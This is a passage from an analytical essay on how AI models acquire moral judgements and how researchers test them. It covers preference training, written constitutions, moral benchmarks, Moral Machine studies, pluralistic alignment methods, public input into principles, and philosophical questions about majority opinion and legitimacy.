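Today's assistants answer moral questions without a norm bank. Most of their information about right and wrong comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text includes advice columns, sermons, court judgments and online quarrels, so a model has to learn something about what people praise and blame to predict it well. Fraser and colleagues cite Schramowski and colleagues, who found a pattern in the internal representations of models such as GPT-3 that corresponds to people's ratings of how acceptable various actions are, even though nobody had trained those models to give moral verdicts.

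Developers then train the model on people's preferences between answers. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula that turned Ana's choices between patients into weights. Developers then train the first model further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters in this process seldom have to say whether an act is wrong. Suppose a user asks whether she has to invite her estranged father to her wedding. One answer tells her it would be rude not to; the other goes through what might matter to her and leaves the decision open. A rater may prefer the second because it is kinder, because it is more thorough, or because he thinks the choice is hers to make. Only the last is a moral judgement, but the training data are the same in all three cases. Moral views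 still get into the model this way, but mixed with opinions about tone and style.

Written principles are the third source, and the one that developers discuss most openly. In Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written principle, and later chooses between pairs of answers by the same standard. These choices replace some of the human ratings. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers, so a model now does some of the work that crowdworkers did for the Norm Bank.

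OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. It sets out how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI has also trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, so that they can work through the relevant rules before they answer.

These documents also allow an assistant to withhold its own verdict, which Delphi's format ruled out. On a question like abortion, Anthropic wants Claude to present the competing views fairly and, by default, not to share its own opinion. The company decides which questions to handle this way, sometimes with input from the public, and that decision is also a moral judgement.

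A written constitution partly addresses Talat and colleagues' complaint that nobody is accountable for a machine's morals. It has a named author, and anyone who objects to a passage can quote it. But it is only one of the three sources of an assistant's moral judgements. Companies publish little of their pretraining text or their raters' choices, so when an assistant calls something rude, an outsider usually can't tell whether the judgement came from the constitution, a rater's taste or pretraining text such as an old Reddit argument.

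## Testing whether a model shares the reasons as well as the verdicts

Someone who can't see how an assistant reaches its verdicts can still count how many match people's. A high count is weaker evidence of shared reasons than it looks, because two judges who have agreed on every case so far can disagree on the next one.

Suppose Dora thinks it is wrong to break a promise, and Emil thinks it is wrong to leave anyone worse off. They read about a man who promised to feed his neighbour's cat but went away for the weekend instead. Both call this wrong, Dora because he broke his word and Emil because the cat went hungry. Then they read about a woman who promised her dying father that she would tend his grave, but never went. Nobody else knew about the promise. Dora calls this wrong and Emil doesn't.

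In most everyday stories about broken promises, somebody suffers, so Dora and Emil might agree on 96 of 100 test cases. A model that judges as Emil does would then match 96% of Dora's labels. On a website where people ask about wills and deathbed promises, Dora and Emil might agree on only 60 of 100 cases, and the model's accuracy would fall to 60%. The four misses in the test were a warning, but a developer who looked only at the score would probably dismiss them as noise.

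### Same verdict, different principle

A tester can look for such differences by asking people and models for a rationale, their stated reason for a verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 short items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi. They kept items whose answers seemed to depend on a moral consideration, not just on wording or plausibility. Five annotators shared the work, with three judging each item, and seven language models did the same task. When annotators or models judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

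The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority label on 88.3–88.9% of items, about as often as two annotators gave the same verdict (88.1%). A majority label is easier to match than one person's verdict, though, because it leaves out individual mistakes.

Some agreement is luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

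If two judges would agree on half the items by chance, an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. Machidon and colleagues report kappas of 0.849–0.857 between the frontier models and the majority, and 0.755 among the annotators. The models therefore appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other, but the raw agreement is nearly identical. The kappas imply a chance agreement of about 22% for the models and about 51% for the annotators, so the models' kappas can't be compared with the annotators'.

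For principles, the researchers used Jaccard overlap:

overlap = principles both chose ÷ principles either chose

If one person chooses harm and promise-keeping, and another chooses harm and respect, they share one of the three principles chosen, so the overlap is 0.33. For questions with a single answer, the researchers counted how often two judges chose the same answer.

| Stated reason | Between annotators | Between frontier models | Between annotators and models |
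|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse (same answer) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (same answer) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The gap between 0.420 and 0.350 is real but modest, and the last column appears to include the weaker open models as well as the frontier ones. People often choose different principles from one another too. The similarity among the frontier models' reasons (0.687) is more striking. It is much higher than the similarity among people's reasons, so consulting three of these models adds less variety than consulting three people.

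The direction of the differences between models and annotators is better evidence than their size. On items about duties, annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, in 26.9% of their choices. Models cited it far less and cited harm, respect and justice more, a difference much like the one between Emil and Dora.

In one item, a person is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Stealing a car is wrong, but that isn't why the excuse fails. Across all items of this kind, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

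The difference doesn't affect the verdict in the toll booth item. In another item, a seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the annotators saw a recommendation as a fair return for good service, while the models required something closer to a formal entitlement.

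A model's verdict score doesn't show how closely its reasons match people's. Claude and Gemini had almost the same score, but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'. The five annotators, however, had a broadly Central European background, and another panel might have ranked promise-keeping lower. The frontier models all date from 2025, so newer ones may give different reasons. As in the kidney interviews, a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

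### Spotting what matters

Almost every word of a one-sentence test item bears on the answer. But someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister may mention the weather, the restaurant and an unpaid loan, and the adviser has to notice that the loan matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to pick out morally relevant details "moral sensitivity", and argues that standard tests require little of it because they leave out most irrelevant details.

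They ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, the models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 vignettes from published research. Both the models and the people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses, and the researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying relevant features, and none did worse than the public on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the biggest lead in identifying features, 0.33 in log odds, so raters would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time.

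The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning raters would prefer its answer to the public's about 41% of the time, down from 53%. GPT-4o and o1 no longer did better than the public, while Llama 3.3 performed about as well as the public in both experiments. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons for the features or drawing conclusions from them.

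This is good evidence that standard vignettes make models look better than they are, but weaker evidence of why. The old vignettes may have been in the models' training data and the new ones were not, so familiarity could explain part of the drop. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the new scenarios, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o. And they chose the best public response to each vignette for the comparison, so a model that lost might still do better than a typical person.

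Few other studies would have caught the problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test language models' moral competence:

| What the paper did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scored the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
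| Gave the model raw information in which to find what mattered | 1 |
| Tested whether the justification really was the basis for the verdict | 0 |

A tester could check whether a model's verdict depends on its stated reason by changing the feature that the reason cites. Suppose a model's output is that the man who neglected the cat acted wrongly because he broke a promise. If the model gives the same verdict when he never made a promise, the verdict didn't depend on the promise. This test takes little effort, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

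Snoswell and colleagues think that researchers should mostly stop looking for right answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would instead check that a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, that it can justify them, that it treats similar cases alike, and that its mistakes are reasonable. These checks are better than accuracy alone, though someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable.

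### The value problem and the norm problem

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, separate two tasks that researchers often run together:

- **The value problem:** given a moral question *q*, predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population *π* would give.
- **The norm problem:** given a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r*, where *r* validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* applied to the morally relevant features of *q*.

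A model can solve the value problem without being able to solve the norm problem, and vice versa. If 70% of a population would say that a doctor may lie to calm a frightened patient, a model solves the value problem by predicting a 70–30 split. Under a theory that forbids all lies, it solves the norm problem by answering that the doctor may not lie and showing that the doctor's proposed statement is a lie.

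Kierans and colleagues object that researchers measure the first ability and then claim to have found the second. A questionnaire may show that a model gives great weight to harm, but people who care equally about harm can still disagree about what to do. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Kierans and colleagues also cite Nunes and colleagues (2024), who gave models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between the two, much as Delphi's verdicts on stories conflicted with the principles it had endorsed.

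The distinction is useful, but the norm problem suits some settings much better than others. A tester can check each step from a hospital's written allocation policy to a decision about a kidney, but everyday morality has no such document. Machidon and colleagues' annotators cited several principles without any theory to rank them. Kierans and colleagues want experts to build shared datasets of what each theory requires. These would make tests easier to compare, but they wouldn't show which theory a model ought to apply, and a model that reasons validly from a bad theory can still reach a bad verdict.

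### Language models in the Moral Machine

The largest comparisons of people's and models' values use the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave these dilemmas to four models. The models' answers broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but often showed those preferences more strongly.

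bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models, most of which judged 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. They measured nine preferences as differences in probability, like the human study, and combined them into a single distance from people:

distance = √ Σ (model's preference − people's preference)²

Larger models were generally closer to people. Among open models, whose sizes are public, the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7–0.8, and the closest model overall, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6.

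A program that chooses at random gives a baseline for these distances. It would score zero on every preference, so its distance from people would depend only on the size of people's preferences. With the paper's rounded human values, that distance is about 1.1 to 1.2. The median distance for open models was 1.2, so half of them were no closer to people than the random program, or barely closer. Two small Gemma models were much further away, at about 2.0. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median of 0.9, as did the proprietary models. That is better than chance but hardly the "relatively close alignment" that bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe.

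Part of the remaining distance comes from models whose preferences have the same direction as people's but are stronger. People's preference for humans over pets is about 0.6, meaning they spare the humans in roughly 80% of such choices. GPT-4's preference exceeds 0.9, meaning it spares them in more than 95%. GPT-4 also favours women, pedestrians and the law-abiding more strongly than people do. A car that used its verdicts would apply people's mild preferences almost as fixed rules.

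Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. The distance for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, and GPT-4o was slightly further away than GPT-4. The study predates today's models, but its results are a reason not to assume that they have converged on human preferences.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a more basic problem in Takemoto's first study. Its program hadn't balanced the two options. For instance, the one that spared more people came first about three times as often as second. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to have moral preferences. Oh and Demberg reproduced the original result for a small Llama 2 model, but when they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed. bin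 Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method for generating dilemmas, so their results may have the same flaw.

With balanced dilemmas, some models had hardly any preferences on many features, though larger models such as GPT-4 still had several. Oh and Demberg then tried 16 versions of the prompt with trivial differences in labels, order, punctuation or wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61% of dilemmas.

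That figure makes the model look less consistent than it is, because a single changed answer out of 16 counts as a failure. With the original labels, a change to the prompt altered about 16% of the model's answers on average, within the 6–20% range for people who judged the same kidney patients again. But those people answered days apart, whereas changes as small as a question mark or a pair of brackets altered the model's answers. The model changed its answers least where people's preferences are strongest. An average of 16% of its answers changed in dilemmas that differed only in species, compared with 70% in those that differed only in gender.

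Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) likewise report that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making. These biases make it hard to infer a model's values from its answers, because an answer may depend more on the question's wording than on its subject.

### Reporting a friend

A model may also represent a moral consideration well but give it little weight. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying the crime's severity and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It used three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

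Models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90% of the time on average, and to the second only about half the time. Asked about a best friend who burgles a house, o3-mini answered that reporting is right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people don't report, because loyalty holds them back. The closer the relationship, the more the models referred to loyalty when predicting what people would do, but the models' judgements of what is right changed much less.

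The researchers call this an inconsistency, which seems too strong, because someone can consistently think that people should report their friends and usually don't. "Do you report it?" is also an odd question for a chatbot, which has no family to protect. The study also doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. In its pilot, four annotators judged 80 scenarios, but they said whether someone should report the crime, not whether people would.

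The results show that the models can describe loyalty as a motive but rarely treat it as a moral reason. Whether that is a fault depends on whether loyalty ought to count. Many people think it does, at least for a minor offence by a parent or a child, and the researchers note that duties to relatives carry particular weight in parts of East and South Asia. A user there might get advice that describes her situation accurately but gives no weight to what she considers her main obligation.

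### Advice that people rate highly

People nevertheless seem to think well of the moral advice that models give. Dillion and colleagues (2025), cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that people perceive a language model's moral expertise as comparable to an expert ethicist's. In such experiments, researchers usually hide whether a person or a model wrote each answer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. Snoswell and colleagues found seven papers that use some version of this test, and several report that people rated the models' answers at least as highly as human ones.

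This is evidence in the models' favour. Advice is of little use to someone who can't follow it or finds it thoughtless, and hiding the source rules out simple prejudice for or against machines. But a rating measures the impression an answer makes on a reader, so a reader who has overlooked the unpaid loan won't mark an adviser down for overlooking it too. Fluent writing may also raise ratings, since *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that sophisticated language may shape how intelligent a model seems.

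Kilov and colleagues' second experiment gives another reason for caution, because raters found professional moral philosophers' answers no better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or lay readers may not recognise what it adds. In the second case, a rating equal to an ethicist's is weak evidence of expertise. The same raters did detect that three models were worse at spotting relevant features, so ratings seem more informative for specific questions like that one.

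Agreement with one ethicist is also a weak test, because a model could match that ethicist's advice perfectly and still give advice that another ethicist would reject. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned to predict the verdicts of a single medical ethicist. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks.

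## When a society disagrees, or agrees on something wrong

When annotators disagree, developers usually keep the majority label and discard the rest. Suppose 100 people judge two acts. Fifty-one think it wrong to move a confused mother into a care home against her wishes, and 99 think it wrong to leave her alone for a weekend without food. Both acts are labelled "wrong" in the training data, so training pushes the model's probability for "wrong" towards 1 in both cases. The labels omit the 49 people who would accept the care home, and if the test also uses majority labels, a model that is certain the move is wrong gets full marks.

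*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on toxic comments showing that a test can overstate a classifier's performance when it doesn't properly account for annotators outside the majority. One classifier scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 once the test properly included those annotators.

### The pluralistic moral gap

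Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how well language models reproduce how people split over moral dilemmas. They took posts from r/AmItheAsshole and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one as a plain account. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might have memorised the verdicts, so the researchers dropped every rewritten post that GPT-4o-mini still identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 each.

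They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements and calculated:

distance = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

If 17 of 32 people accept what somebody did and the model outputs "acceptable" all 32 times, the distance is 1 − 0.53, or 0.47.

The best single models, from OpenAI, had an average distance of about 0.25, and a panel combining ten models' answers had 0.22. Models were close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the distance rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the panel, because even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Telling the models to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't help.

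The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because a model that always gives the same answer can match a unanimous crowd perfectly but is far from a divided one whichever answer it gives. The result shows that someone who asks a model about a hard dilemma will probably get the same verdict as everybody else who asks, and won't learn that people are divided. It doesn't show that models judge hard dilemmas badly.

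Russo and colleagues also sorted the values in people's and models' rationales into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference could be stylistic, since the models were all asked for short rationales while the commenters wrote whatever they liked.

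To narrow the gap, the researchers counted how often commenters mention each value on a given topic. For each answer, a program picks a few values at random, with common ones more likely to be picked, and adds them to the prompt as a profile for the model to reason from. The average distance fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%.

For the most divided dilemmas the distance fell from 31 points to 5, which looks too good. Even a perfect model would answer an evenly split dilemma like a fair coin, and 32 tosses of a fair coin miss an even split by about 7 points on average. The researchers also drew the profiles from the same collection of rationales they tested on. The average improvement is large enough that the method probably helps, but somebody should repeat the test on new dilemmas.

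The people in the comparison are forum users who choose to comment and can see one another's verdicts, so they may not divide the way the public would. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent people who disagree.

A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as some population does. Asked about the care home, it would output "wrong" to 51 users in 100 and "acceptable" to the other 49. That suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a daughter seeking advice would get an answer that depends on luck. A sentence reporting the split would help her more. The developer also has to choose the population, and the model will often output harmful opinions that are common in it. Distributional alignment is how closely the model's spread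 of answers matches the population's, and Russo and colleagues' distance is a simple measure of it.

An **Overton** model presents all the reasonable answers together. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political views that a public considers acceptable. To find that range, a developer could survey people, group similar answers, and set a minimum level of support. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one, and suggest stating how much support each view has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to answer this way. An earlier system needed several models, plus another to summarise their answers.

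A **steerable** model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer names, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can lead the model to stereotype. Demographic labels are especially risky because they predict an individual's judgement poorly.

These methods are designed for questions that divide people. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. This standard of correctness works well for cases like leaving a confused woman without food. But it also counts an answer as correct just because nearly everyone agrees with it, and nearly everyone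 in a society can agree on something terrible.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the developer decide whose disagreement counts. It predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. The model combines numerical representations of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. The group data help predict the labels of annotators who have rated few comments, and the individual data let the model learn how each annotator differs from their groups.

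A developer then chooses the composition of a twelve-person jury, such as six men and six women, or four seats for women whenever the comment concerns women's rights. The program draws annotators who fit, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result and how often the juries differed. It can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the decision.

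Juries composed by eighteen moderators of online communities had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries drawn from the dataset would have had. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions of the jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

Of these methods, this one shows most clearly who holds the power, because anyone can read the list of seats and object to it. It also makes it easy to pick a jury for the verdict it will give. The jurors' judgements are only predictions. Unlike real jurors, the people whose judgements are predicted don't hear evidence or argue with each other, and they never learn that they were used as jurors.

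| Method | Care home (51 to 49) | No food (99 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |
| Distributional | "Wrong" 51% of the time | "Wrong" 99% of the time |
| Overton | Both views | "Wrong" |
| Steerable | Depends on the perspective named | Depends on the perspective named |
| Jury | Depends on the seats | "Wrong", unless someone seats the dissenters |

### What post-training removes

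Steering works only if the model can still express the other view. After pretraining, a model usually can, because its training data includes writing from people on every side. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model towards preferred answers, moves models away from the public's spread of opinion. They compared the models' survey answers with the public's, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance grew from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 after it for one version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma.

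Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how a slight majority can turn into a strong preference. The usual training objective rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original version. For two competing answers, the best solution is:

new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × reward gap)

A larger *β* means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If raters prefer one answer by 51 to 49, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(51 ÷ 49), or about 0.04. Starting from even odds, a *β* of 10 gives the majority's answer a probability of 60%, and a *β* of 100 gives it 98%, even if no rater thought the minority's answer unreasonable.

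In their main experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday decisions that divide people along six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model for each side of each dimension, and always rewarded the copy for choosing that side. The copies soon chose the rewarded side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of training.

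The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. When the instruction failed on multiple-choice questions, they chose the rewarded answer whichever side the prompt asked for. In most of these cases they could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Their ability to take the other side in their own words lasted longer but also declined.

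The researchers took Llama checkpoints that had almost completely lost the ability and gave them a short round of extra training only in identifying which answer belongs to which side. Steering success rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. However, the two tasks used similarly worded prompts, which may account for part of the recovery.

Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target for how often each view should appear and penalising the model for departing from it. In their theory, the result is a compromise between the target and the distribution that ordinary training would give. For example, if ordinary training would give two views a split of 98 to 2, and a target of 50 to 50 has equal weight, the resulting odds are √(98 ÷ 2) = 7 to 1, or about 88 to 12. Their tests of this method are preliminary, and somebody has to choose the target.

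The experiment deliberately used one-sided training, but commercial models learn from many mixed signals. It therefore doesn't show how much today's assistants have lost. It does give developers a reason to test whether a model can still argue for a view, as well as which view it gives by default.

### Public input into written principles

Another approach is to ask the public for principles instead of verdicts. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants needed some familiarity with generative AI.

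Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and knew that the researchers would use the result to train a chatbot. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after voting on 30 statements they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. To choose among the statements, the researchers multiplied the groups' levels of support:

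group-aware consensus = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B)

A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. A statement that 98% of group A and 60% of group B support scores only 0.59, although its overall support would also be about 85% if A were twice as large as B. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution contained as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's. They reworded the chosen statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

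About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On political surveys, its answers were 2–3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum, apparently because it followed the public's vote for impartiality and declined to answer more often.

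Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The constitution also leaves the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because the multiplication gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no such protection. The bigger limitation is that the method selects statements nearly everyone accepts, so it leaves out contested norms, as Rawls's procedure did. It is a good way to find common ground but helps little with the care home.

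OpenAI later ran a similar exercise. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the company's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

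A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that these participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and it omits the request for Islamic context. The two versions predicted people's rankings equally well, but this is weak evidence that nothing important was lost, because the scores are averaged over all raters and would barely change if the predictions got worse for a few of them.

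### Crowd wisdom

Even a perfect record of people's moral judgements would not show whether those judgements are right. To conclude that an act is wrong because most people judge it wrong, one needs a reason to think that the majority's judgement either is evidence that the act is wrong or makes it wrong.

The French mathematician Condorcet supplied the best-known argument for the wisdom of majorities in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer, and that each of *n* people, an odd number, independently gets it right with probability *p*. Then:

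*P*(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But a larger group also magnifies a tendency to be wrong, so if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

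Moral judgements can't be checked against a measurement, as guesses of an ox's weight can, so nobody can establish that *p*, the probability that a judge is right, is above one half without already knowing some of the answers. The judges must also be independent. Forum commenters aren't, and neither are people who grew up with the same schools and sermons.

In 1959, about 67% of Swiss voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage in federal elections. In 1971, about 66% of another all-male electorate accepted it. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if the voters had been independent and right more often than not, the majority would almost certainly have been right both times. The two majorities gave opposite answers, so the theorem's conditions failed in at least one of the votes, but we can't tell from the vote counts which one.

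Popular opinion on women's suffrage and slavery may have been wrong partly because no one asked women or enslaved people. Most free people in many societies accepted slavery. This is a strong reason to include the people affected, but a better sample would not always have been enough. Women helped lead the campaigns against women's suffrage in Britain and the United States.

### Relativism

The theorem could still hold in the Swiss case if the right answer changed between 1959 and 1971, as some relativists would say it did. On the simplest form of relativism, "wrong" means "against the norms of this society". An accurate survey of a society's norms then shows what is wrong there, without any further argument.

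If right and wrong depend on what "this society" believes, we need to know which society is meant. In Switzerland's 1959 referendum on women's suffrage, the cantons of Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel voted in favour, but the country as a whole voted against. If each canton's majority decided what was right there, denying women the vote was wrong in Geneva and right in Bern, and it is unclear whether the cantonal or the national view applied to a Genevan, who was also Swiss. A society that splits 51 to 49 on care homes arguably has no norm on the question for a model to learn.

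Simple relativism also implies that anyone who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it was mistaken. A subtler relativist can reply that a society's real norms include its deeper commitments, such as equality before God, and that abolitionists understood these better than slaveholders did. This view is much more plausible, but it no longer supports reading a society's norms from surveys, because a thousand quick verdicts on slavery would not have revealed what people's deeper commitments required of them.

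### Democratic legitimacy

A democrat can concede that majorities are sometimes wrong and still hold that everyone should accept the outcome of a fair vote. Huang and colleagues take this view, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, not to identify the true moral theory. People who lose may accept a result if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

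A fair vote is the most promising basis for deciding how a public chatbot should behave, because some rule has to apply and people won't agree on which. Such a vote can make it legitimate for the chatbot to decline to take sides on abortion, but it doesn't settle whether abortion is right.

Legitimacy requires more than a set of labels. Huang and colleagues' participants knew what they were voting on, unlike Delphi's annotators. But 1,002 Americans can hardly authorise rules for users in other countries, and in a democracy people who lose a vote can campaign and vote again. OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and outside reviewers, but users elected none of them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*,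 in the California Law Review, argues that whether AI should help identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and shouldn't depend on a chief executive's resolve.

### Reflective equilibrium

Under Rawls's method, a widespread judgement is a starting point that may have to be rejected. His conditions for a considered judgement rule out much of the old consensus. Slaveholders, for example, stood to gain from their verdict, and enslaved people had no fair chance to state their side. The judgements that remain must then fit with people's other judgements, so a man who thought that nobody should be taxed without a vote had to explain why women could be taxed when they couldn't vote.

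On this account, consensus is some evidence that a moral judgement is right, particularly when it holds among people with different interests who have heard each other's arguments. The strength of that evidence depends on how people reached agreement, which labels don't record.

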